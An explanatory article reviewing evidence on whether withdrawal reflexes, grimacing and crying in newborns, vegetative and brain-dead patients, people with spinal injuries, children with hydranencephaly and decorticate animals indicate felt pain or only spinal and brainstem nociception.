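# Reflex or felt pain: withdrawal from harm in newborns and in patients without working cortex

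## Pain, nociception and people who cannot report

Some people react to injury but cannot say whether it hurts. They include newborns, adults whom brain damage has left awake but unresponsive, and children who lack most of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. All of them may pull a limb away, grimace or cry. Neurologists, paediatricians and philosophers disagree about whether they feel pain, because the spinal cord and the brainstem (the stalk between the spinal cord and the rest of the brain) can produce much of this behaviour without the cortex. The disagreement affects everyday decisions about painkillers and sometimes decisions about whether to continue life-sustaining treatment.

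### Three cases

Hospital staff take blood from newborns by pricking the heel with a small blade. The baby's leg jerks back, and often the other leg moves too. In *The relationship between nociceptive brain activity, spinal reflex withdrawal and behaviour*, Hartley, Goksan and colleagues (2015) used scalp electrodes to record full-term babies' brain activity during this procedure. One pattern of activity was much weaker after a sham prick, in which the blade never touched the skin. Many babies also grimace or cry, but many others show no facial reaction. The dispute is over whether the baby feels the prick as pain, and Hartley and colleagues accept that there is ultimately no way to know this about people who cannot speak.

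An adult in a vegetative state has periods of wakefulness but shows no behavioural sign of awareness. When a doctor examining such a patient presses hard on the bed of a fingernail, the patient may pull the hand back, grimace and groan, and the heart may beat faster. Patients may even shed tears, but they do not try to avoid or stop whatever is hurting them, according to Wade and Hanrahan's *Do some people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness experience pain?* (2025). Researchers disagree about whether these patients feel pain. Levy, Sidtis and colleagues (1987) measured the brain's use of glucose in vegetative patients and concluded that they cannot experience pain. Wade and Hanrahan think that a patient who shows pain behaviour probably has an unpleasant experience, but one that carries no meaning and leaves no memory.

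In hydranencephaly, most of the cerebral hemispheres die before birth and are replaced by fluid, while the brainstem largely survives. A child with this condition will probably cry if a needle hurts them, though the evidence comes from caregivers' reports about pain in general. *Consciousness without cortex* (Aleman and Merker, 2014) surveyed 108 caregivers, and 96% of those who answered the question said that their child feels pain. Of the 85 who described how the child shows it, 70 mentioned crying, screaming or whimpering, and a few mentioned stiffening, grimacing or flinching. Yet 91% had never seen the child turn to, touch or rub a part of the body that hurt, which severe motor disability could explain. Researchers still dispute whether the crying expresses distress or is a pattern that the brainstem can produce without the child feeling anything.

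### Nociception and felt pain

A noxious stimulus is one that damages tissue, or would do so if it continued. Nociception is the nervous system's detection and processing of noxious stimuli, whether or not the person feels anything. Felt pain is the unpleasant experience. The two often occur together, but neither guarantees the other. Pain can occur without a stimulus and need not match the severity of an injury (Contrada, Morone and colleagues, 2026, *The Meaning of Pain in the Clinical Management of Patients*). Leeches and marine snails have nerve cells specialised for nociception (Allen, 2004, *Animal Pain*), but whether a snail feels anything is an open question.

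In its 2020 revision, the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that either accompanies real or threatened injury to the body's tissues or resembles an experience that does. In the six accompanying notes, it distinguishes pain from nociception, warns against inferring pain from activity in sensory neurons alone, and states that "inability to communicate does not negate the possibility" that a human or other animal is in pain.

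That last note answers an old objection to the 1979 definition, which covered experiences associated with damage or "described in terms of such damage". Critics objected that infants and people with dementia cannot describe their experiences. Some neonatal specialists remain dissatisfied. Canepa, Raffini and Ramenghi (2024), in *Terminology matters*, argue that the new notes help with patients who can talk but do little for early life. According to one note, for instance, people learn the concept of pain through experience. A newborn without that concept might still feel pain, and the definition allows for this but doesn't help anyone establish it.

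### From the skin to the cortex

Nociception begins at nociceptors, nerve endings in the skin and other tissues that respond to damage or the threat of it. Their fibres run into the dorsal horn, the rear part of the spinal cord's grey matter. Some of the signal passes from there to the nerves that move the limb and produces the withdrawal reflex, which automatically bends the limb away from a noxious stimulus without needing the brain. The rest travels up towards the brain.

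Several of the ascending tracts end in the brainstem. One reaches the reticular formation, a network that regulates alertness, so a noxious stimulus can wake a person up. Another helps to turn the eyes and head towards the stimulus. Others reach the periaqueductal grey, a column of cells in the midbrain (the top of the brainstem) that takes part in defensive movement, changes in heart rate and crying out. The periaqueductal grey also sends signals down to the spinal cord that weaken or strengthen the nociceptive signals passing through it.

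The spinothalamic tract continues to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Contrada and colleagues describe two broad streams from there. The lateral part of the thalamus projects to the somatosensory cortex, which maps the body. This stream supports the sensory side of pain, meaning where it is and how strong it is. The medial part works with the insula and the cingulate cortex, two regions folded inside the hemispheres, and with deeper structures such as the amygdala. This stream supports the affective side, meaning how bad the pain feels and how urgently the person wants it to stop. Prefrontal and other cortical areas add memory, expectation and an understanding of what the pain means.

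Wade and Hanrahan illustrate the difference between the sensory and affective parts of pain with a stretched spastic muscle. A conscious person might describe a deep or tearing sensation in that muscle, which is the sensory part. The affective part is the unpleasantness, which would be much the same whichever muscle the therapist stretched. This part matters more for a patient who cannot speak, since someone could in principle suffer without being able to tell where the trouble is.

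The sensory and emotional sides of pain are not separate systems, one of which an injury can remove cleanly. Allen describes how philosophers came to accept that the two can separate completely, partly because of early reports about patients after surgery on the prefrontal cortex. Later, more careful testing found that these patients complained less spontaneously but tolerated sudden noxious stimuli worse than before. Allen adds that brain imaging shows sensory processing in areas that textbooks had assigned to emotion. A scan showing damage to one of the regions above therefore does not establish which side of pain a patient has lost.

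### What "conscious" means

People who argue about these patients often mean different things by "conscious". The word can mean being awake, with open eyes and a cycle of sleep and waking. It can mean having any experience at all, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. It can also mean reflecting on an experience, such as knowing that one is in pain, wondering why, and dreading more of it.

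Feeling a simple pain requires experience but not reflection, and being awake does not guarantee experience. Vegetative patients are awake by definition, so their open eyes do not show whether they feel pain. The philosophical blog post *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?* applies the same caution to children with hydranencephaly. They sleep, wake and respond, but this does not settle whether they have experiences, which is hard to determine without language.

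The opposite mistake is to assume that patients who cannot think cannot feel. Levy and colleagues wrote that the vegetative state leaves "a body that can no longer think or experience pain". Their measurements gave good reason to doubt that the patients could think. The conclusion about pain follows only if feeling depends on the same cortical activity as thinking, and others deny that it does. Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026), in *When does consciousness arise?*, define consciousness as the capacity to feel and locate its basis in the upper brainstem.

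*A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) polled 247 people at two conferences on consciousness. Three quarters said that newborns are typically conscious, 9% said that they are not, and the rest were undecided. About 87% thought newborns have sensory experience, and the same share thought they have affective experience, but only 24% thought they have cognitive experience. About half thought that self-consciousness appears after the age of six months or so. The poll records only opinion, and the respondents were volunteers who made up roughly a fifth of those registered. Still, it suggests that most specialists no longer doubt that babies feel just because they doubt that babies can think.

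### The patients

The vegetative state, also called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, can follow a coma after injury or loss of oxygen. Some patients who meet the bedside description have covert awareness. When asked to do something, they show brain activity that follows the command but make no visible response. Contrada and colleagues report that in some studies close to a quarter of clinically unresponsive patients had covert awareness.

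Patients in a minimally conscious state show small but definite signs of awareness, which may come and go. At the lower end, a patient may follow a moving object with the eyes or move a hand to the place that hurts (localisation). At the upper end, some obey commands or say intelligible words. Contrada and colleagues consider conscious pain more likely at the upper end but cannot exclude it at the lower. Wade and Hanrahan reject the categories because arousal varies by degrees and from hour to hour.

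Hydranencephaly occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 births, and the most widely accepted cause is blockage of the arteries that feed the hemispheres. According to the review *Hydranencephaly*, babies who survive to birth often suck, swallow and move normally at first, but floppiness, irritability and seizures become marked within days. Many die in infancy, but Aleman and Merker traced some who lived past thirty.

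Unlike the other groups, newborns have a healthy brain that is still developing. Researchers compare them by postmenstrual age, the number of weeks since the mother's last period. A full-term baby is born at 37 to 42 weeks. Connections between the thalamus and cortex form around week 25, according to *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, so most preterm babies in intensive care already have them.

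Patients described as having no cortical function usually have some. In the vegetative patients whom Levy and colleagues scanned, the cortex used 2.73 milligrams of glucose per 100 grams of tissue each minute, about 40% of the 6.82 measured in healthy people. Children with hydranencephaly often keep some cortex, typically at the back, along the midline and on the underside of the temporal lobe, though researchers usually don't know whether it works. Newborns have a whole cortex that is immature but active. Anyone who cites these patients as proof of pain without a cortex therefore has to show that the remaining tissue played no part. An argument that they can't feel pain because the cortex has gone has to account for how much of it is left.

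### Inferring pain without a report

In adults who can talk, researchers can check a sign of pain against self-report, which is the gold standard and agrees well with activity in the cortex. *Prefrontal Cortical Near-Infrared Spectroscopy for Acute Pain Assessment in Infants* acknowledges that no measure has that standing for infants. Researchers therefore calibrate measures of behaviour and brain activity on people who can report pain, then apply them to those who cannot.

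The Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool, a scoring sheet for patients on ventilators, was built this way. Contrada and colleagues summarise the original study of 105 people who had had heart surgery. Observers scored facial expression, movement and muscle tension, and the conscious patients also said whether they were in pain. The observers also scored 33 of the patients while they were still unconscious and could not give an answer to compare with the score.

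Using the scores in unconscious patients assumes that the signs they measure still track felt pain when the brain changes, which may not be true. In healthy adults, the withdrawal reflex grows stronger as reported pain increases because the same signal from the skin drives both, not because the pain causes the reflex. If injury destroys whatever turns that signal into an experience, the reflex can continue without pain. Brain activity is also an uncertain sign of pain. Researchers once called the regions that respond to noxious stimuli the "pain matrix", but Contrada and colleagues emphasise that many of these regions respond to any event that grabs attention.

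The Nociception Coma Scale-Revised, designed for people with disorders of consciousness, gives higher scores when an examiner presses on the nail bed than when the examiner taps the shoulder. The score therefore depends on the stimulus, which makes it evidence of nociception. But testing the scale on these patients could not show whether it also measures felt pain, because there were no reports of pain to compare the scores with.

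Allen finds the same weakness in arguments about animals. One person can list the ways a dog's behaviour and nerves resemble a human's, and a critic can list the differences, but they can't settle whether the dog feels pain without a theory of why a given resemblance matters. Using humans as the standard can also lead to overestimating or underestimating animal pain. A floor at 45°C would hurt a barefoot person but perhaps not a desert-dwelling kangaroo rat, while a loud ultrasonic tone that no human can hear might hurt a dog.

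Doctors can miss pain because paralysis or sedation hides it, or because a baby's face stays still. They can also see pain where there is none, since agitation has other causes and eyes water when tears fail to drain. Patients whose pain is missed suffer through procedures that staff could have made easier. Treating pain that does not exist can also do harm, because sedating drugs can mask the signs of returning awareness that doctors are looking for. *Unveiling what is absent within* (Tovar and Thoeny, 2020) describes a boy with hydranencephaly who became dependent on the opioids he received in palliative care and, at 22 months, spent 24 days in hospital being treated for withdrawal. That harm may have been justified if the drugs were relieving pain he felt, but it was needless if he felt nothing.

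The possibility of pain can also affect whether treatment should continue. Wade and Hanrahan cite a case in the UK's Court of Protection in which it influenced the judgment about a patient's best interests. Demertzi (2012) reports that ethicists disagree about how to respond to suspected pain. Some hold that it can count against prolonging life, because further treatment would expose the patient to more suffering. Others hold that the proper question is how much pain relief to give.

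## What the spinal cord does without the brain

A baby's leg jerks back from a heel prick, and a vegetative patient may pull a hand away when a doctor presses on a fingernail. The spinal cord can produce both movements by itself. People who have lost all feeling in their legs after a spinal injury may still pull a foot away from a harmful stimulus, and rats with a severed spinal cord can learn to hold a leg in a position that avoids a shock. Withdrawal alone is therefore weak evidence that someone feels pain.

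### The withdrawal reflex

When a noxious stimulus activates nociceptors in the foot, their fibres carry the signal into the spinal cord. Interneurons, which connect other nerve cells, pass it to the motor neurons that make muscles contract. *Central Pattern Generator for Locomotion* reports at least two interneurons on this path. Where both are excitatory, the flexor muscles contract and the leg bends. Where one is excitatory and the other inhibitory, the signal relaxes the extensor muscles, which would otherwise hold the leg straight.

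If the stimulus is strong, further interneurons carry the signal across the cord and produce the opposite pattern in the other leg, where the extensors contract and the flexors relax. This crossed-extension reflex helps that leg bear the body's weight while the other foot is lifted. Charles Sherrington first described both patterns in animals, according to *Integration of bilateral nociceptive inputs tunes spinal and cerebral responses*. The crossed response survives when researchers cut the cord at chest level.

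The withdrawal reflex is fast. In *Experimental nerve block study on painful withdrawal reflex responses in humans*, Thorell, Mahns and colleagues (2024) gave healthy adults brief shocks to the sole of the foot. Across 198 reflexes, the shin muscle responded 65 to 137 milliseconds after the shock, with an average of 91. Six participants also pressed a button as soon as they felt pain, which took them about 260 milliseconds. This shows that the movement doesn't depend on a decision to move. It does not prove that the leg moves before the pain begins, because pressing a button also takes time.

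Withdrawal does not always mean bending every joint, since bending can push the skin harder against whatever is hurting it. *The nociceptive withdrawal reflex does not adapt to joint position change* explains that in rats, each area of skin is linked to the muscles best placed to protect it. In humans, the response of the shin muscle similarly depends on which part of the sole receives a shock.

The response also depends on what the leg is doing. In *Modulation of the nociceptive withdrawal reflex in walking*, Reeves, Thacker and colleagues (2026) shocked the arch of the foot in 16 people at five points in the stride as they walked on a treadmill. The size of the reflex depended on the timing of the shock in almost every muscle they recorded. The knee bent more when the leg was coming off the ground, although the movements varied widely. A sharp bend just as the leg takes the body's weight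 could cause a fall.

The brain may account for some of this adjustment in healthy people, but the cord can do a good deal alone. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments on cats that had regained the ability to step on a treadmill after their spinal cords were severed. When something touches the top of the paw as the leg swings forward, the leg bends. The same touch while the leg is moving backward makes it straighten. If the paw keeps meeting an obstacle at the same point in the swing, the bend grows stronger and stays stronger for several steps after the obstacle is removed.

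The brain helps keep the reflex accurate. Rats refine the direction of withdrawal after birth, and cutting the cord can undo that refinement, so that a limb sometimes moves towards the noxious stimulus.

### How closely the reflex follows pain

Researchers record the reflex by electromyography, which picks up a muscle's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. They usually trigger it with five very short shocks within about 20 milliseconds, which feel like one. Reeves and colleagues found each person's threshold by raising the current in steps of 2 milliamps until a reflex appeared, then lowering it in steps of 1 milliamp until it disappeared. To avoid mistaking background noise for a reflex, they counted a response only if the muscle's activity exceeded its resting average by at least ten standard deviations.

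In the 1970s the French researcher Jean-Claude Willer found that the current needed to trigger the later part of the reflex was close to the current at which people began to report pain. Some researchers therefore treated the reflex as an "objective" measure of pain, according to *Assessing signs of central sensitization*. Some later work found a looser match. In the 2024 experiment by Thorell and colleagues, the typical participant felt pain at 2 milliamps but showed no reflex until 13.5, so a person can evidently be in pain while the leg stays still. The fine needle electrodes used may have contributed to the gap between the two currents.

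In healthy people, a reflex without pain is less common. Participants in the same experiment rated 9 of the 198 reflexes as painless, possibly because their attention had wandered. The share was higher in an earlier study with electrodes on the skin, Thorell, Ydrefors and colleagues (2023), *Investigations into an overlooked early component of painful nociceptive withdrawal reflex responses*. Participants, half of whom had the chronic pain condition fibromyalgia, rated 63 of 445 reflexes below the level they called pain.

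Comparisons between patients and healthy people also separate the withdrawal reflex from reported pain. *Automated Nociceptive Withdrawal Reflex Measurements Reveal Normal Reflex Thresholds* compared 29 people with fibromyalgia and 21 healthy volunteers. The patients reported more pain from the electric shocks, but about the same current triggered the reflex in both groups. Reflex thresholds correlated with pain ratings among the patients but not among the healthy volunteers.

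In *Pupil dilation evoked by painful electrical stimulation is abolished during pain inhibition*, Wagenaar-Tison, Deldar and colleagues (2025) gave 20 volunteers painful shocks, some of them while the volunteers counted down from 5,000 in steps of 17. Counting lowered their average pain rating from 38 to 24 out of 100 but did not reduce the withdrawal reflex. It also abolished the pupil widening that normally follows a painful shock, a response that depends on the brainstem. The distraction therefore seems to have acted above the spinal cord. Other distracting tasks have weakened the reflex as well as the pain.

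In 2024, Thorell and colleagues produced the opposite case, pain without the reflex, by inflating a cuff around the ankle until the fastest nerve fibres stopped working. The reflex disappeared in all 22 participants, and doubling the current did not bring it back. The shocks that had previously triggered it still hurt. Average pain ratings fell from 2.8 to 1.8 out of 10, a difference that could be due to chance. Even in healthy adults, therefore, pain and withdrawal are not reliable measures of each other.

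### Withdrawal after spinal cord injury

People with a complete spinal cord injury can say what they feel while researchers watch their leg movements. In *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes* (2023), Franz, Heutehaus and colleagues aimed brief pulses of laser heat at the feet and lower legs of 15 people with spinal injuries and 12 without. The six injured participants who had no feeling or voluntary movement below the injury all rated the laser pain 0 out of 100 wherever it landed.

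The injured group withdrew more readily than the healthy group. About 74% showed some reflex in the later of two time windows, compared with 28% of the healthy participants. These figures combine complete and partial injuries, so they do not give a separate rate for the six people who felt nothing. *Recovery of neuronal and network excitability after spinal cord injury* reports that after an injury that abolishes voluntary movement, the usual early reflex disappears, but even weak shocks make the flexor muscles contract after a delay of more than 100 milliseconds.

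Doctors noticed reflexes without sensation long before they could record them. *The Doctrine of the Reflex-Function, in Its Relations to Physiology*, a nineteenth-century review, describes patients with injured or diseased spinal cords whose legs made "distinct and vigorous" movements in response to slight irritations they did not feel.

Some of these reactions look much more like distress than a simple jerk of the leg does. *Reflex Conditions in Gross Injuries of the Spinal Cord*, an early clinical account, describes a "mass-reflex" in which scratching the sole of the foot or the abdomen could make the legs bend in spasm and the bladder empty, and cause heavy sweating. Bodily signs of arousal can therefore accompany withdrawal without any feeling of the stimulus, which weakens the case for reading those signs as pain in people who can't speak.

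Four of the six people with complete injuries in the laser study had pain. Three of them had neuropathic pain (caused by damage to the nervous system itself) below the injury, and they rated their worst pain that day between 5 and 7 out of 10. The same people felt nothing when the laser heated their skin. Their brains could still generate pain but did not receive the signal from the laser.

### Movements after brain death

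Doctors diagnose brain death when a patient is in an irreversible coma, has no brainstem reflexes and does not breathe without a ventilator. Limb movements are still common in these patients. *Finger Flexion to Noxious Stimulation in a Brain-dead Patient* (Khan, Newey and colleagues, 2018) describes a 41-year-old woman whose brain had swollen after her heart stopped. When doctors pressed on the nail of her fourth finger, her third finger bent over the course of about a second.

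Khan and colleagues also summarise earlier studies. In one group of 52 brain-dead patients, 35% withdrew the foot when doctors stimulated the sole. In another group of 63, 79% had reflexes of some kind. *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* gives a lower range of 11% to 44% for spinal reflexes. Some of the difference may be because observers miss small movements. The most dramatic movement, the Lazarus sign, occurs in about 4% of patients, whose arms rise and then drop onto the chest.

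Brain death affects the spinal cord much as cutting the cord high in the neck would. *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain* explains that the cord is at first unresponsive, a state called spinal shock. Over the following hours its reflexes can return and become exaggerated, because the brain no longer suppresses them. Surgeons removing kidneys from brain-dead donors have seen the abdominal muscles contract, and have recorded changes in heart rate and blood pressure when they handled the lining of the abdomen.

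Brain death shows less clearly than a complete spinal injury what the cord does on its own. *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* reports that about 20% of correctly diagnosed patients still have some electrical activity in the brain, and argues that the bedside tests do not establish the loss of every brain function. Researchers who studied rhythmic toe movements in brain-dead patients concluded that the movements came from the cord, partly because stimulating a nerve produced no response in the cortex. That result alone does not rule out the brainstem as the source. After a complete spinal injury, doctors know where the break is and can ask the patient what they feel.

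### Could the spinal cord feel something itself?

A person with a complete spinal injury can report only what reaches the brain. The cord below the injury might have some feeling of its own but be able to express it only through movement. Some nineteenth-century physiologists took this possibility seriously after watching frogs with severed cords make movements that seemed purposeful.

No report from the patient could rule out pain in the severed spinal cord, because the part of the nervous system that speaks has lost contact with the part that supposedly feels. The loss of the fibres to the brain doesn't rule it out either, though spinal researchers often give this as the reason an animal with a severed cord perceives no pain. It shows that the brain receives nothing from the cord below the cut, but leaves open whether the cord itself feels pain.

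There are still reasons to doubt that the isolated cord feels pain. Known connections between nerve cells can account for the withdrawal, and nothing else about the isolated cord requires a feeling to explain it. In healthy people, felt pain can fall while the spinal reflex stays the same, as it did during the mental arithmetic. This suggests that the pain people report depends on what happens above the cord. It doesn't exclude a separate feeling that nobody can report, but it gives no reason to believe in one. Any such feeling would also not be the patient's own pain in the ordinary sense, since the patient sincerely says that nothing hurts.

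The Edinburgh physician William Alison accepted that paralysed patients' legs moved without their feeling anything, but denied that this showed sensation to be irrelevant in healthy people. He argued that a damaged nervous system might produce by another route a movement that feeling normally helps to cause. Alison was right that the inference is limited. Spinal injuries show that withdrawal can happen without felt pain, but not that people with intact nervous systems feel nothing when they withdraw. A newborn's brain does receive signals from the heel.

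### Movement under anaesthesia

Patients under general anaesthesia sometimes move when the surgeon makes the first cut. Anaesthetists measure the strength of an inhaled anaesthetic by its minimum alveolar concentration, the concentration in the air sacs of the lungs at which half of patients or experimental animals no longer move in response to a noxious stimulus such as an incision. For many years, people naturally assumed that the drug stopped the movement by making the brain unconscious.

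Experiments in the 1990s suggested that anaesthetics stop movement mainly by acting on the spinal cord. The anaesthetist Ira Rampil and his colleagues found that the concentration of anaesthetic needed to stop rats moving hardly changed when they removed the forebrain, which includes the cortex, or when they cut the spinal cord off from the brain. If anaesthetics stopped movement mainly by acting on the brain, either operation should have made a large difference.

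Joseph Antognini and Kevin Schwartz studied goats in which they could separate the head's blood supply from that of the rest of the body. When the anaesthetic isoflurane reached the whole animal, a concentration of about 1.2% was enough to stop movement. When they delivered it mainly to the head, they needed about 2.9%. Anaesthetising the brain can therefore suppress movement, but at ordinary concentrations isoflurane does so mainly by acting on the spinal cord.

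A patient who moves during surgery is therefore not necessarily awake or in pain. The drug may also suppress the spinal cord enough to keep a conscious patient still.

### Learning without a brain

The spinal cord can produce fixed reflexes without the brain. The psychologist James Grau and his colleagues tested whether it can also learn, meaning whether shocks would have a lasting effect on later behaviour. They used spinal rats, whose cords they had cut at chest level so that the brain could neither receive signals from the hind legs nor control them.

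Grau, Barstow and Joynes (1998), in *Instrumental Learning Within the Spinal Cord*, placed each rat in a tube with its hind legs hanging down. An electrode on one paw touched a salt solution whenever the leg straightened. In "master" rats, that contact switched on a shock to the shin muscle, which bent the leg and ended the shock. Each master had a "yoked" partner that received the same shocks at the same moments, so the two rats differed only in whether leg position controlled the shock.

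Earlier researchers had used similar pairs and found that masters kept their legs out of the solution for longer. Critics showed that this could happen without learning. Suppose each leg simply jerks up when shocked and then slowly sinks. The master's leg gets a shock as soon as it touches the solution, so it never stays there long. The yoked rat's leg may touch first and then stay in the solution until the master's leg comes down and triggers a shock. The master would then spend less time in contact even if neither rat had learned anything.

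Grau's team therefore measured how long each bend lasted. For each minute of training, they calculated:

average bend = (60 seconds − time in the solution) ÷ (number of bends + 1)

A leg that bent ten times and spent 5 seconds in the solution would score 5 seconds. A master rat whose leg responded purely mechanically should bend it more often than its yoked partner, so its bends should, if anything, be shorter. Instead, the masters held their legs up for longer and longer during the 30 minutes of training, while the yoked rats did not.

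The shock had to be moderate. *Impact of behavioral control on the processing of nociceptive stimulation* (2012), a later review from Grau's group, reports that rats soon stopped responding to weak shocks and that very strong shocks produced only the mechanical pattern the critics had predicted.

The researchers then gave every rat shocks that it could control. Former masters learned faster than rats with no previous shocks. The yoked rats failed to learn, even though they bent their legs more often than any other group and so had plenty of chances to learn. Uncontrollable shock had impaired their ability to learn from the shocks without making them unresponsive. The effect resembles learned helplessness, in which intact animals given shocks they cannot control later fail to avoid shocks that they could.

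In further experiments, six minutes of uncontrollable shock, or about 180 brief pulses, blocked learning for up to 48 hours. Shocks to the opposite leg or the tail had the same effect. Training with controllable shock beforehand prevented the impairment.

Master and yoked rats received identical shocks, so the number, strength and timing of the shocks cannot explain the difference in learning. Soreness, fatigue and general excitability should have affected both groups. Learning did depend on when the shocks came relative to the leg's position. When the researchers delayed both the start and the end of each shock by 100 milliseconds, the masters no longer learned, but delaying only the end made no difference. The rats were therefore learning from the start of the shock after they straightened the leg, not from the relief after they bent it.

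Crown, Ferguson and colleagues (2002), in *Instrumental learning within the spinal cord*, tested whether the learning took place in the cord. Rats did not learn if the researchers first cut the sciatic nerve, which carries signals between the leg and the cord, or numbed the cord with a local anaesthetic. Training one leg also helped the rats learn with the other, which a change in the trained leg's muscle could not explain.

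The muscle does, however, help to maintain the posture. In their 2024 review, Grau and colleagues report that once a rat had learned to hold its leg up, the leg stayed up even after they numbed the cord, cut the sciatic nerve or removed the part of the cord needed for learning. Curare, a drug that blocks signals from nerve to muscle, made the leg drop. Training seems to have strengthened the connection between nerve and muscle. The cord is needed for learning, but much of what keeps the leg up afterward may lie outside it.

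A second laboratory has found similar learning in mice. According to *brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought*, an account by RIKEN, the Japanese research institute where the study's leader works, mice learned within ten minutes to keep a leg raised without input from the brain. The next day, the researchers swapped the roles of the master and yoked mice, and the former masters still kept their legs up. Silencing one group of nerve cells near the back of the cord prevented learning. Silencing another group near the front, a day after training, made the mice behave as if they had never learned. In mice, at least, some of the memory does depend on the cord. Lavaud, Bichara and colleagues (2024) published the full experiment in *Two inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall of spinal sensorimotor adaptation*.

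This learning is narrow. Grau's group can strengthen a bend that the shock already causes, but it cannot use the same shock to teach a rat to straighten its leg, or use another reward to teach the bend. The researchers suggest that because signals about leg position regularly come just before the shock, those signals begin to trigger bending themselves, which slows the leg as it sinks towards the solution.

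Cutting the cord may also make it learn more readily than an uninjured cord would on its own. In an adult animal, the chemical messenger GABA usually quietens nerve cells in the cord. After the cord is cut, GABA loses much of that effect, and rats fail to learn if a drug restores it. The experiments still show that withdrawing from a noxious stimulus, and learning to hold a limb where the stimulus does not recur, can happen without a brain, so seeing either in a patient does not show that the patient felt anything.

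## What the brainstem adds: animals and children without a cortex

A spinal cord disconnected from the brain can still pull a leg away from a shock and learn to keep it away, but it cannot produce a grimace or a cry, because the motor neurons that move the face and vocal cords are in the brainstem. The brainstem also contains cells that adjust the heart rate. Rats still react to an injured paw after researchers cut the brainstem off from everything above it, and children born with almost no cortex cry at things that are normally painful. Researchers disagree about whether the brainstem produces only the outward signs of pain in these cases or also the feeling.

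### Grimacing, crying and escaping

Much of this behaviour depends on the periaqueductal grey in the midbrain, which acts on cells lower in the brainstem that control breathing, the voice, posture and the heart. According to Merker's *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), the periaqueductal grey consists of lengthwise strips, each serving a broad strategy, such as coping with pain that the animal can escape or pain that it can't. In animals, stimulating the strips for escapable pain produces fight or flight and raises heart rate and blood pressure, while stimulating the strip for inescapable pain makes the animal go still and slows its heart.

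Small currents passed through electrodes in the midbrain, or the region just above it, tend to produce whole, natural-looking actions, such as exploring, feeding or defence. Stimulating higher or lower regions more often produces fragments of an action. The cortex therefore doesn't have to assemble an escape from separate movements.

Surgeons have also stimulated the periaqueductal grey in conscious patients, who reacted with powerful emotions. This links the region to feeling as well as behaviour. But these patients still had a cortex, and the stimulation may have produced the emotions only by affecting it.

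### Rats and cats without a cortex

Animal experiments can show what survives without the cortex. Decorticate animals have lost the cortex but keep deeper parts of the forebrain. In decerebrate animals, researchers have cut the brainstem off from the whole forebrain.

*The formalin test* (1977) introduced a procedure in rats and cats that has provided some of the best evidence about injury. The researcher injects dilute formalin, an irritant, under the skin of the forepaw and scores behavior such as keeping weight off the paw, lifting it or licking it. Formalin acts for much longer than a shock or a pinch, so the test is closer to a real injury. Rats typically respond in two phases, with a burst of activity in the first few minutes and, after a lull, a longer bout that can last about an hour.

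The McGill University thesis *Neural mechanisms of pain and opioid analgesia in the formalin test* (1992) tested how much of the nervous system the response to formalin needs by cutting through it at successive levels. The response was complete as long as the brainstem stayed connected to the spinal cord. Other researchers found that cutting the spinal cord weakened the early flinching and abolished the later phase. The cord therefore needs the brainstem to produce the full response.

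If the decerebrate rat's response is complete, it includes licking the injected paw. That would mean the brainstem can guide the animal to the site of the injury, which resembles localisation more than withdrawal. This is a reason to be cautious about treating localisation as a sign of minimal consciousness, although reaching with a human hand relies on the cortex much more than licking does in a rat.

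Morphine reduces the response to formalin in intact rats. Matthies (1992) reported that decerebrate rats also responded to formalin, but that morphine did not reduce their response. Morphine must therefore affect this behaviour at least partly through the forebrain. This could mean that the forebrain produces the unpleasantness that morphine relieves, or that the brainstem can produce felt pain but has lost a route by which morphine would normally dampen it.

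Rats without a cortex do much more than react to injury. Merker reports that the neuroscientist Ian Whishaw's rats stood, climbed, swam, groomed, ate and defended themselves once they had recovered from surgery. A casual visitor would not have noticed their impairment. Females that lost the cortex soon after birth could raise pups, though with some deficits as mothers. Cats that lost it in infancy found their way around by sight and touch and learned to use a visual cue in a maze.

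In a commentary published with Merker's article, the neuroscientist Walter Freeman questioned how much cortex these animals had really lost. Six-layered neocortex covers most of a mammal's hemispheres, but an older, simpler kind of cortex serves smell and memory, and some operations to remove the cortex leave it intact. Freeman once watched rats whose neocortex a colleague had temporarily silenced with potassium chloride, and saw surprisingly little change in them. Animals that had lost all their cortex and the striatum beneath it, keeping only an "island" of hypothalamus, seemed to him to have no purposes left. He concluded that purposeful behaviour depends mainly on the older cortex.

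Merker replied that Whishaw's operations had removed the neocortex and the cingulate cortex, and that male rats could still mate when surgeons removed the hippocampus as well. In another experiment, rats learned an avoidance task after losing the entire telencephalon, which includes the cortex and the structures directly beneath it. Merker accepted that larger removals cause larger deficits, but rats evidently need no cortex for some purposeful behaviour.

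Solms and Panksepp (2012) argue in *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* that consciousness does not depend on the cortex, citing the emotional behaviour that survives in such animals. The psychiatrist Ralf-Peter Behrendt, another commentator on Merker's article, thought that decorticate animals might turn towards things and defend themselves without being aware of anything. Both views are consistent with the behaviour, so choosing between them requires an account of what the brainstem would have to do to produce a feeling.

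### Merker's theory

Merker counts any experience as conscious, however simple, and treats the ability to reflect on it as an additional ability that few species have. The theory starts from the problem that an animal must constantly decide what it needs most, which thing around it to deal with and what to do with its body, and each choice affects the others. For example, the best piece of food for a hungry animal may be a small one that it can reach before a rival does.

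Merker argues that a brain can decide more efficiently if it brings all this information together in one place and one format. The upper brainstem is well placed to do this. The superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, contains layered maps of the space around the animal, based on sight, hearing and touch, and helps to select a target. The periaqueductal grey beneath it and the hypothalamus supply information about the animal's needs and emotional state. The substantia nigra, also in the midbrain, passes on information about possible actions from the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the forebrain. The cortex can influence behaviour only through connections that pass through this region, because the motor neurons that work the muscles all lie in the midbrain or below it.

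Merker proposes that the brainstem compares needs, targets and actions by maintaining a simulation of the body within its surroundings. The simulation has a viewpoint inside the head, and the animal's current needs influence it as feelings. Merker's boldest claim is that a brain making decisions this way is conscious.

People hardly notice their breathing until the oxygen or carbon dioxide in their blood reaches a dangerous level, and then they feel panic. On Merker's account, the feeling begins when the whole animal must act to keep breathing, by clearing its airway or getting out of a pit full of carbon dioxide.

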